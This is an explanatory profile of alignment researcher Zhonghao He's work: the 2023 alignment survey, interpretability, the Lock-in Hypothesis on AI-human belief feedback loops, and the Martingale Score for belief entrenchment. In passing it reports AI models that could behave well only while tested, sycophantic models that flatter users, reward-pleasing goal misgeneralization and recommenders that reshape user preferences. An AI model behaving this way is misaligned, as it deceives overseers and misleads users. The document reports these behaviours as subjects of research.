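# Zhonghao He on AI alignment and AI's effects on human belief

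## Who is Zhonghao He, and what was his part in the alignment survey?

Zhonghao He (何忠豪) is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. He studied at the University of Cambridge and helped to write a long survey of the field in 2023. He has since studied what happens to human belief when people get most of their information through AI systems, a question the survey covers in only a few lines. He has done nearly all of this work with co-authors, most often Tianyi Qiu, who was previously at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and on Peking University's alignment team, according to the Foresight Institute profile *Tianyi Alex Qiu*.

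In a September 2025 version of his website, He names two "Hamming problems", his term for the most important problems he can work on. The first is whether feedback loops between people and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, will lead humanity into a lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to change. The second is whether anyone can train truth-seeking AI, meaning AI that weighs evidence and can revise its own starting beliefs, once AI agents mediate almost everything people read and hear. By the end of 2025, the first problem had led to the paper *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and the second to *Martingale Score*. His long-run aim is AI for "human excellence" and moral progress, though he concedes that making those terms workable will take a lot of effort.

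Zhonghao He warns on his web CV that his path may look winding. He studied English and global studies for his bachelor's degree at Shantou University in southern China (2014 to 2019), and spent a summer studying cognitive science and philosophy at Stanford. From June 2021 to February 2022, he held a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a programme on threats to humanity's survival, and studied China's approach to AI. He did his Cambridge master's in AI ethics and society from September 2022 to July 2025, on a scholarship from the funder Open Philanthropy. The coursework included reinforcement learning and game theory as well as ethics and governance.

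He held research posts that overlapped with his degree. In the second half of 2023 he worked on the survey with Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. His 2025 CV then lists three remote posts. From October 2024 he co-led the lock-in paper at the University of Washington, supervised by Professor Max Kleiman-Weiner. From January 2025 he worked with Maarten Sap and Hirokazu Shirado at Carnegie Mellon on confirmation bias in LLM reasoning. His project with Andreea Bobu at MIT, which began in June 2025, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to infer what people want and how much they understand.

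His latest dated statement about his own position appears to be on the September 2025 website, where he describes himself as a master's student about to graduate and looking for a research post or a PhD. The bibliography page *Zhonghao He* lists two preprints from 2026, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* in January and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* in March.

### The survey and its framework

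*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), introduces the field to researchers who are new to it. Ji and colleagues start from the fact that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. "Human intentions" can mean a direct order, the wish behind the order, or the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, and "human" can mean one user or all of humanity. So they describe an aligned system by four properties, abbreviated as RICE.

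Robustness means that a system works reliably in unfamiliar situations and when someone is trying to break it. Interpretability means that people can understand its inner reasoning. Controllability means that people can direct it, correct it and shut it down, and ethicality means that it follows society's norms and values. Ji and colleagues treat these four properties as intermediate objectives that serve alignment. In their view, the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard is narrower because it leaves out robustness and controllability.

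Ethicality is the shakiest of the four. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that universally consistent human values may not exist, which leaves open whose norms an AI system should follow. They also point out that a system can do what a malicious user wants, which makes it aligned with that user but dangerous to other people.

The other half of the framework is a cycle with two phases. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. It consists of learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, which occurs when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those in its training. Backward alignment consists of assurance, which tests and inspects the system to check whether the training worked, and governance, which makes and enforces rules around it. People use what they learn in the backward phase to change the requirements for the next round of training.

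Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer health questions. Its developers first write down measurable requirements, such as that the chatbot must refuse to help with a poisoning and must never invent a dosage. They then show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is the best-known case of preference learning, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers.

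Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either one an exact score. But a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is. Ji and colleagues borrow an example from Casper and colleagues in which action A always yields 1, while action B yields 10 in 40 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest. A wins 60 per cent of the time, so a system that learns from comparisons will favour A, even though B yields 4 on average. How developers build the comparison data matters too. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of current practice, divides the work into producing candidate answers, judging them, and turning the judgements into training examples, and traces how choices in this process alter the signal the model learns from.

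The chatbot was trained on tidy questions, but the public will send panicked ones, and some users will try to trick it. A subtler danger is that it may have learned to give the answer the rater likes instead of the correct answer. In training, these two goals may have called for the same replies nearly every time, so the difference would only show after release. The survey's term for this is goal misgeneralization. One response is adversarial training, in which developers feed the chatbot inputs designed to make it fail and train it on the results.

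In the backward phase, testers run safety evaluations, hired attackers probe for weaknesses, and researchers examine the network's internals. Outside auditors, regulators and monitoring after release are meant to catch what the tests missed. If these checks show that the chatbot agrees with users who arrive with a wrong diagnosis of themselves, the developers add a requirement that it correct such mistakes, and they train it again. (Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy.) The name "backward" is slightly misleading, since Ji and colleagues want this checking to go on before, during and after training.

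Ji and colleagues meant the cycle to improve on an older division of the field into outer alignment (giving the system the right objective) and inner alignment (making sure the system pursues it). Critics had complained that people understood those terms differently. In the cycle, learning from feedback roughly matches outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift roughly matches inner alignment. The cycle also includes assurance and governance, which the older division left out. The gain is mostly practical, because each of the four parts corresponds to work done at a known stage in a system's life, so a newcomer can see where a paper belongs.

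In light of He's later work, the cycle's weak point is its dependence on human judgement. The chatbot's developers will go back to the public for more of that judgement after people have spent a year talking to the chatbot, which may have changed what they think. Ji and colleagues touch on this in about a sentence of a very long document, citing Kenward and Sinclair's argument that the values in AI systems should keep developing over the long term so that nobody locks in today's values permanently.

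### What He wrote

Zhonghao He is the eighth of the survey's 25 authors. In a November 2024 CV, he describes his contribution as an overview of interpretability for safety and alignment (He, 2024). He does not claim credit for RICE or the cycle.

The survey argues that safety guarantees should, in principle, be easier to get for a system that people can look inside than for a black box. Tests of behaviour can miss a deceptive model, since it could behave well whenever it is under test. The survey groups interpretability methods by when researchers apply them. Some researchers design networks that are easier to read from the start, often with some loss of performance, while others try to work out what a finished network is doing.

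Circuit analysis, which belongs to the second kind of work, looks for a small sub-network that carries out a particular job. When the survey appeared, the largest success in explaining a language model's natural behaviour was a circuit of 28 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down to lunch, and Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Anna". The result is impressive, but the model is small and the task very simple, and according to the survey, most circuit analysis had been limited to toy models.

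Probing takes fewer resources. A researcher trains a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to see whether it can detect some concept, such as the place a sentence is about. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The researcher also needs examples of the concept to train the classifier, so probing cannot find a feature for which nobody has prepared examples. For safety work, this looks like the most serious limitation in the overview, because a dangerous feature may well be one that nobody anticipated.

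The last part of the overview describes three obstacles. The first is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so a network cannot be understood neuron by neuron. A promising way around this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the mixed signals of a group of neurons into individual features. The second obstacle is scale, since methods that work on toy models may not work on real systems. The third is evaluation. Nobody knows a network's true inner logic beforehand, so it is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right.

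Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters, and that researchers now also have methods that put a model's internal states into ordinary language. They still treat it as an open question whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they propose a common framework for judging claims about what goes on inside a model.

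### Publication and uptake

Zhonghao He listed the survey as under review at *ACM Computing Surveys* in his 2025 CV. The journal published it in April 2026 as *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, with "contemporary" replacing "comprehensive" in the title.

He also states in the November 2024 CV that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the survey's framework. That is a large claim for a research survey, and his CV is the only source for it here. He does not repeat it in his shorter 2025 CV.

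The survey's uptake among researchers is easier to see, though the meanings of its terms have shifted. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) adopts the distinction between forward and backward alignment but defines backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. Ji and colleagues would put most such retraining in the next forward phase. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both RICE and backward alignment. It proposes keeping the learned objective separate from the model so that different institutions can inspect, certify and reuse it. This would turn backward alignment from passive evaluation into a branch of engineering.

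### Borrowing from neuroscience

He went on to lead his own interpretability project, which began in December 2023. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have already spent decades on the problem that interpretability researchers now face. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. He and colleagues propose an approach from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one should study such a system at three levels. They illustrate these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices as decimal numbers, adds the rightmost digits first and carries. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or a silicon chip.

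To study deception in AI at the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what purpose the lie serves. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth alongside an intention to say something else. At the implementation level, they would ask which parts of the network carry this out. Zhonghao He and colleagues think that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level, which is perhaps the primary one. The paper proposes which questions to ask, so its value depends on whether researchers who follow it find things they would otherwise have missed.

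One neuroscience method that He and colleagues place at the computational level compares a real system's conclusions with those of an ideal reasoner. The ideal is usually Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a claim by the rules of probability when evidence arrives. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the bus is not coming today, and then finds the stop empty. If an empty stop has a probability of 90 per cent when there is no bus and 30 per cent when there is one, the commuter should now put the probability of no bus at (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 67 per cent. If there had been a queue, the probability should have fallen to about 9 per cent. A commuter who had already decided that the bus was not coming, and took the queue as further evidence of this, would be breaking the rule. The Martingale Score, which He later developed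 with Qiu, Shirado and Sap, tests for a related fault in the reasoning of LLMs.

### An early paper on agents

Zhonghao He's concern with what AI does to the people around it goes back to his first months at Cambridge. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) aims to anticipate the harms of AI systems that act with less and less human direction. He was one of the eleven authors, out of 22, who had a major part in the writing. Chan, Salganik and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less its operators need to spell out how to reach a goal, the more it acts on the world without a person in between, the more it behaves as though pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. For example, someone using a search engine for a literature review still chooses the papers and writes the review,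 whereas a more agentic system produces the review from the topic alone, and the user has no say in which papers count as relevant.

Chan and colleagues argue that calling software an agent does not relieve its makers of responsibility, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. The harms they expect include slow effects across whole societies, a loss of collective power to make decisions, and extreme concentrations of power. They wrote in 2023 that the systems they had in mind were not yet in wide public use. Such systems now are, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites their paper, looks at how software developers oversee the agents they work with.

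Chan and colleagues also observe that a system can influence its users without being designed as an agent. Depending on its training, even a simple program whose only task is to predict what people will like can improve its score by changing what they like. In the alignment survey, Ji and colleagues call this mechanism "auto-induced distribution shift" and give the example of a recommender system that shapes its users' preferences.

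## Do chatbots lock in what people believe?

People adopt some of what they read from chatbots, and developers then train the next version on those people's writing and judgements. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that people will find hard to give up whatever the evidence. Qiu and He, who contributed equally, wrote the paper with Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. The paper contains a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chat logs. The model shows clearly how lock-in could happen, but there is little evidence that it is happening, and some of that evidence is contradictory.

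The closest comparison is with echo chambers on social media. A recommender system picks content for each user separately, so it may push groups of users apart. Developers mostly train a chatbot on everyone's feedback at once, so the result would be a single echo chamber for everyone. Qiu and colleagues say that personalised chatbots would only divide it into smaller ones. They acknowledge that reviews of social media research have reached no firm conclusion about echo chambers, so the comparison supports the hypothesis only modestly.

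Lock-in also differs from model collapse, in which models get worse because developers train them on text that other models wrote. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes model collapse as a loop in the data and places the newer worry a step earlier, in people. A developer could guard against model collapse by filtering machine-written text out of the training data, but that wouldn't remove beliefs that people picked up from a chatbot and then wrote down themselves.

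### How double counting could produce lock-in

Suppose many people want to know how many minutes a medicine takes to work. In each round, everyone makes one measurement, which is noisy but right on average. Each person's private belief is the average of their own measurements. Its precision (the reciprocal of its variance) grows with every measurement, so we can express precision as a number of measurements.

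Each person also has an aggregate belief, which combines the private belief with what they hear from others. To combine them, the person adds the precisions and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which is correct as long as the sources are independent. Other people see only the aggregate belief.

The trust matrix is a table of how much weight each listener gives each source. A weight of 1 means the listener takes the source's precision at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means the listener treats a belief reported as resting on 50 measurements as though it rested on 5. With a chatbot, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ1, which represents the strength of preference learning, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2. The users don't talk to each other, so all other weights are zero.

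Nobody keeps track of where the evidence came from. If a user with ten measurements reports a belief to the AI, and the AI repeats it back at full weight, the user seems to have twenty measurements. The user mistakes the AI for an independent source, and the AI's developers make the same mistake about the user, so both count the inflated belief again in the next cycle.

A belief takes two rounds to travel from the users to the AI and back. With N agents (one AI and N − 1 users), it comes back multiplied by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. If this product is below 1, the belief's influence shrinks with each round trip and new measurements outweigh it, but if the product is above 1, its influence grows. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone converges on the true value when the product is 1 or less, and that the probability of anyone doing so is zero when it is more than 1. They also extend the result to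 users with different levels of trust, and to trust that changes slowly over time.

With 100 users and one AI, a weight of 0.1 in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. The group still finds the truth, though it becomes overconfident. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 over two rounds, so precision eventually grows by about 10% per round. By round 100, each user is as confident as if their belief rested on about 756,000 measurements, although the whole group has made only 10,000. Measurements from the first round carry roughly 100 times the weight of those from round 50, so early noise is nearly impossible to correct.

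The theorem as printed mistakenly uses the symbol for the private estimate, which is an average of independent measurements and will reach the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix defines the error on the aggregate estimate, so the theorem should be read as a result about that estimate.

The theorem also establishes only that the group settles on a wrong value, not how wrong it is, but Qiu and colleagues' equations give the size of the error for this example. If only the users make measurements, the final error is typically about 2 per cent of the error in one person's single measurement. Even with weights of 0.5 in each direction, it stays under 10 per cent, because the noise in a hundred people's measurements largely cancels out. A large error would require a mistake that many people shared from the start, or a bias in the AI itself, and the model includes neither. It is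 more worrying that the group stops learning. If the manufacturer changed the medicine and it began to take twice as long, users would go on making accurate measurements, but their aggregate beliefs would hardly change.

The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With 100 million users, weights of just 1 in 10,000 in each direction would reach it, but only if the AI adds up everyone's evidence as though each person were a separate source. If training averages people's views instead, each user's weight is one divided by the number of users. The product is then λ2, and lock-in requires users to give the AI's belief more weight than their own. Qiu and colleagues touch on this in a footnote, noting that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. They also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that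 don't come from people, but leave open how these would interact with the loop.

### The simulation

The model only covers questions with numerical answers. To see whether something similar happens with opinions, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with views on a topic from the Reddit forum *r/ChangeMyView*. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

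In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", which was another copy of the same model, and then restated its belief in under ten words. The agents' instructions described the authority as an expert, though it took its views from the group. GPT-4.1 then placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly bunched around 0.9.

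This looks like lock-in, but the design makes it hard to say what caused it. Qiu and colleagues report no control condition, such as a run in which the authority could not see the group's beliefs. The agents received no outside evidence, so the simulation can't show whether they would have resisted it, and such resistance is half of what lock-in means. The instructions also told the agents not to call the issue complex and to take an unambiguous stance, which alone might push a group towards the ends of a scale.

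There are also signs that the model's own leanings influenced the results. On population decline, the agents went from strongly holding one view to strongly holding the opposite, which is odd if the loop amplifies what a group already believes. In a related set-up, simple Bayesian agents started evenly balanced on whether Barack Obama was a good president, but became highly confident in a value of 0.89 after consulting an LLM authority. Some of the final statements hardly read as extreme, such as "Discourse has worsened mainly due to societal, political, and media factors."

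An earlier simulation shows how easily a detail of the set-up can produce something that looks like lock-in. Simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 facts, and in two of three runs a single topic took over the list ("research integrity" in one, "thalamus" in the other). The effect vanished when Qiu and colleagues removed the rule that cut the list back to 100 items. They dropped the design and described the problem in an appendix.

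Later simulations suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the LLM's instructions and on who takes part. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an LLM instructed to be neutral weakened echo chambers and made the group's opinions converge towards the middle. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two experiments that compared different kinds of groups. Shiiku and colleagues found that AI-only groups lost diversity when they revised stories, while mixed groups of humans and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Gaubert and colleagues report preliminary signs that mixed networks end up less polarised. A simulation in which LLMs play all the people may therefore exaggerate how readily a real population would converge.

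### The chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models on a free website whose users agreed to share their data. The version they used has 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. They treated a fall in the variety of ideas as an early sign of lock-in.

They used an LLM to list the concepts in each conversation, more than five million in all, then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad families nearer the trunk. To calculate their main measure, lineage diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that held both. The score is low when most pairs share a small branch, which means people are talking about closely related things. It ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for wholly unrelated ones. The main analysis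 covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most relevant to morality, politics or religion.

The central test concerned the dates on which the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people talk about, such as the seasons, change gradually. If the trend in diversity bends sharply downwards on the day of a switch, the new version is a natural suspect. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches that the data allowed them to test, two for GPT-3.5-turbo and one for GPT-4. (The abstract speaks of "sudden but sustained drops", but this test looks for a change in slope.)

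Other results are mixed. The variety of value-laden concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. For the second GPT-3.5-turbo switch, only two of the six versions of the measure showed a statistically significant fall, and one showed a rise. Across all concepts, Qiu and colleagues found that diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo users fell over time, but the trend reversed when they removed messages that looked automated.

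They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check whether the change came only from different people arriving. After each update, these users' diversity was lower than the other factors in the regression would predict, on all six versions of the measure. Only two of the six results were significant, and the result for the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). That regression covered only 181 people. In a separate exploratory analysis, diversity fell as heavy users had more conversations and rose among light users, perhaps because light users who found the chatbot unhelpful left.

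Even a clean result about the diversity of topics would be limited evidence about beliefs. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides mention the same concepts, and a population could agree completely about abortion while still asking about many other subjects. Topic diversity could also fall because people had learned what a chatbot is good for.

The test at the switches also can't isolate the effect of newer training data, because a new version may differ from the old one in its style, its abilities and what it refuses to do. Any of these differences could change what people ask. A bend on the day of a switch is evidence that the new version affected users' messages, but it doesn't show that the version had learned people's beliefs and fed them back. Qiu and colleagues say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops" and call their evidence preliminary.

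WildChat's users are also unusual. Qiu and colleagues assume that they resemble ChatGPT users in general, because the loop would run through the much larger public that OpenAI learns from. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later and larger release of WildChat with the records of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It found that WildChat heavily overrepresents expert users and contains a large share of automated requests. WildChat's mix of uses also changed, with the share of conversations devoted to generating text rising from about 23 to 55 per cent between early 2023 and September 2024.

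They found that Copilot's users as a group changed a good deal over six months, but individuals changed little, and most of the shift came from new people arriving with different habits. A trend across a whole website can therefore look like a change of mind when nobody has changed. The per-user regressions were meant to deal with this problem, but they are the weakest part of the WildChat results.

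*Doom Researching* (2026) cites the WildChat analysis as partial evidence that AI narrows the range of ideas in circulation, but notes that diversity rose in some periods. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on another company's logs.

### Does AI use make people's ideas more alike?

Studies of individual users have found both narrowing and broadening in what people use chatbots for. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users narrowed the range of tasks and subjects they brought to the chatbot by roughly 10 to 30 per cent over time, which they interpret as settling into habits. Less active WildChat users broadened their range. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories that 300 people donated for research. The diversity of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025 on a standard index.

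These histories suit the question better than WildChat, where nearly 95 per cent of users in the larger release have only one conversation, by Karnam and colleagues' count. A person can explore more topics and still become more like everyone else, if everyone takes up the same new topics. The chatbot may encourage this. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of its suggestions for what to discuss next rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent.

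Experiments can compare people who use AI with people who don't, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews several that found a loss of variety. In one, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but more alike as a group. Others found similar losses in collaborative writing and brainstorming. These experiments are better evidence of homogenisation than anything in the WildChat analysis, but they concern what people produce with AI's help, and people's beliefs may not change.

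Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect. They asked 844 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire, after reading examples from earlier participants and, in some groups, from ChatGPT. Answers grew more alike in the groups that saw only human ideas, as each person built on the last, but in the groups that saw many AI ideas, answers were more varied overall and variety developed faster.

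The two sets of results may be compatible. Participants in this experiment only read the AI's ideas, whereas those in many of the others worked with an AI on the task. The ChatGPT ideas also came from outside the group and did not change in response to what participants wrote. In the lock-in model's terms, the AI was an independent source, so there was nothing to count twice. The experiment therefore shows that contact with AI does not always narrow people's ideas, but it did not test the feedback loop.

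*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs. In this controlled experiment with 4,088 Americans, conversations with LLMs moved people's views on policy questions in much the same way as organised public deliberation does. The spread of opinion grew after the conversations, whereas lock-in would narrow it, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). The experiment also found no significant difference in how its six LLMs changed people's views. This fits the lock-in hypothesis better, since it suggests that a choice of chatbots may do less to protect variety of opinion than one would hope. None of the models learned from the participants and then talked to them again, so this experiment did not test the loop either.

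A fall in diversity might also be temporary. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that AI first makes ideas more uniform, which then helps people in different fields understand and combine each other's work. Variety would later recover, provided that people actively select and rework what AI gives them. The theory has no data behind it, but it can be tested. It would be wrong if novelty fell and never recovered, or if it rose from the start. One year of WildChat is too short to tell a temporary dip from the beginning of lock-in.

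## Does AI reasoning follow the evidence?

Lock-in would be less of a worry if chatbots could correct the beliefs they pick up from people, which requires reasoning that can overturn a model's first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test for this without knowing the right answers. Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu contributed equally to the paper, which appeared in December 2025. In its experiments, reasoning usually strengthened whatever view a model started with, a tendency the paper calls belief entrenchment. The finding is consistent across models, but the score can mislead in both directions, and the experiments gave the models no new evidence to follow.

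### How the score works

The commuter's 40 per cent belief at the bus stop would rise to 67 per cent if the stop were empty and fall to about 9 per cent if there were a queue. By the commuter's own figures, the stop will be empty 54 per cent of the time. The average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is, is therefore 40 per cent, the same as the original belief.

If someone follows the rules of probability, their beliefs have the martingale property, which means that the average of the beliefs they might hold next equals the belief they hold now. In symbols, E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p, where b is the current belief and Δb is the next change in it. Zhonghao He and colleagues informally describe this as a ban on predictable updates, but it only restricts the average. For example, someone who is 99 per cent sure of something should expect to become slightly surer most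 of the time and much less sure occasionally.

To calculate the score, they record a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fit the line Δb = M × b + c, where b is the starting belief and Δb is the change. The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

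If the score is 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 does not drift, a belief b changes by 0.1 × (b − 0.5). A belief of 0.9 therefore rises by 0.04, and a belief of 0.1 falls by 0.04. The published scores are per reasoning step, so small scores can add up. With a score of 0.037, a belief of 0.9 would reach about 0.98 after five steps if the same linear relationship held at each step.

### The experiments

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. Each model reasoned either by chain-of-thought, writing out its thinking step by step, or by debating a copy of itself. It had either no system prompt, a prompt to be critical of its own opinion, or a "prior-conforming" prompt that forbade it to mention the opposing view.

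The questions came from three domains. Forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket were about events that the models could not have read about in training. Statements from *r/ChangeMyView* were about values and had no agreed answer. For paper review, the model acted as a conference area chair and decided whether to accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

"Belief" here means the confidence that a model's text expresses. GPT-4o scored it by reading the reasoning and giving a probability after each step. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score measures how far the reasoning would sway one reader. The internal confidence of the model that wrote the reasoning may be different.

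With chain-of-thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had positive scores, 48 of them statistically significant. The three negative scores all came from paper review under the prior-conforming prompt, even though that prompt tells the model to entrench itself. He and colleagues report average scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for *r/ChangeMyView* and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review figure ignores minus signs, and the average with them is 0.057. Under every prompt, every model showed more entrenchment on *r/ChangeMyView*, where nobody can check the answer, than on forecasting.

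Telling a model to think critically made little difference. Across the study, the average was 0.072 with the critical prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the prior-conforming prompt. Prompts mattered more in chain-of-thought forecasting, where the calculated averages were 0.018, 0.031 and 0.062, in the same order.

Debate looked better on forecasting, where 12 of its 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but this does not hold for paper review, where all 18 debate scores were positive and averaged 0.143. The comparison is also rough, because a turn in a debate may be longer than a step of chain-of-thought.

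They also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it flattered users. With no system prompt, it scored 0.070 on *r/ChangeMyView*, and a version from a week later scored 0.067. The other prompts in the two tests differed in design, but on this evidence the score does not detect sycophancy, perhaps because the conversation had no user to agree with.

### Does entrenchment make forecasts worse?

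He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. In forecasting, the set-ups with larger Martingale Scores (again ignoring minus signs) had worse Brier scores. With chain-of-thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent.

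In their results, the researchers extend the link to paper review, but they contradict this in their limitations, where they write that they did not demonstrate it there and attribute this to noise in conferences' decisions. The evidence for the link therefore comes from forecasting alone.

They also call the effect on forecasting causal, which overstates the evidence. Each data point represents a whole set-up, so a prompt that bans opposing arguments could raise the Martingale Score and separately make the forecasts less accurate. Regressions that control for the prompt, the model and other factors make this less likely but don't rule it out.

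A single step of entrenchment should reduce accuracy very little. If events that a model rates at 90 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time, moving to 94 per cent raises the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0916. Either the error builds up over many steps, or the models that show entrenchment are also worse forecasters for other reasons. On average, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth.

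### What can distort the score

He and colleagues begin their paper with a stubborn person who refuses to be shown wrong. If that person never changed their mind, they would get a perfect score of zero. So would someone who added five points to every belief whatever the evidence, because the line would be flat in both cases. The paper addresses neither case. The score may therefore make debate look better than it is, since debate produced smaller updates than chain-of-thought.

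A reasoner can also get a positive score without being biased. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that events it rates at 70 per cent happen 74 per cent of the time, and events it rates at 30 per cent happen 26 per cent of the time. Reasoning that moved the forecasts to 74 and 26 per cent would make them more accurate, yet its score would be 0.2, higher than any chain-of-thought score in the study. An ideal Bayesian would have started at the right figures, but a model gives its first answer before it has done any reasoning.

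The Brier results count against this explanation for forecasting, since higher scores went with worse forecasts. *r/ChangeMyView*, which has the highest chain-of-thought average, cannot be checked this way. The claim that entrenchment is worst on questions of value is therefore the most vulnerable to this objection.

Errors in measuring starting beliefs push the score down. If GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high, the measured change that follows will be too low by the same amount. When such errors account for 5 per cent of the variation in measured starting beliefs, an unbiased reasoner will score about −0.05. The paper does not correct for this, so entrenchment may be stronger than the published figures suggest.

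The way GPT-4o rated the steps may also push the score up. It received all the steps at once, with an instruction to rate each as though it had read only that far. If it saw that an argument ended in a firm yes, it might rate the opening slightly too high, and an unbiased change of mind would then look like entrenchment. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, and concluded that judge bias was highly unlikely to explain their results. But raters who all see the full transcript could share this error. Showing the judge one step at a time would settle the matter at little expense, since the whole study cost 1,500 dollars.

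A bigger limitation is that the experiments don't test how models respond to new evidence. A model receives no new information during chain-of-thought. In paper review, for example, the reviews are in the prompt from the start. He and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how models handle their own reasoning, and they leave outside evidence to future work. They found that a model's reasoning tends to strengthen the view it already holds, which is a different fault from ignoring a fact that someone gives it.

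Ilanyan and Jain come closer to testing that second fault in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*. They had Llama-3.1-70B play poker and compared its 1,084 stated beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The model's beliefs stayed slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the ideal reasoner would conclude from both the cards and the opponent's play. Llama-3.1-70B is now an old model, and the study covers a single game.

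### Newer models and training

DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it scored significantly lower than the others. Developers now train most leading models in a similar way, so current models may do better. But He and colleagues did not study this kind of reasoning systematically, and nobody appears to have published Martingale Scores for current models.

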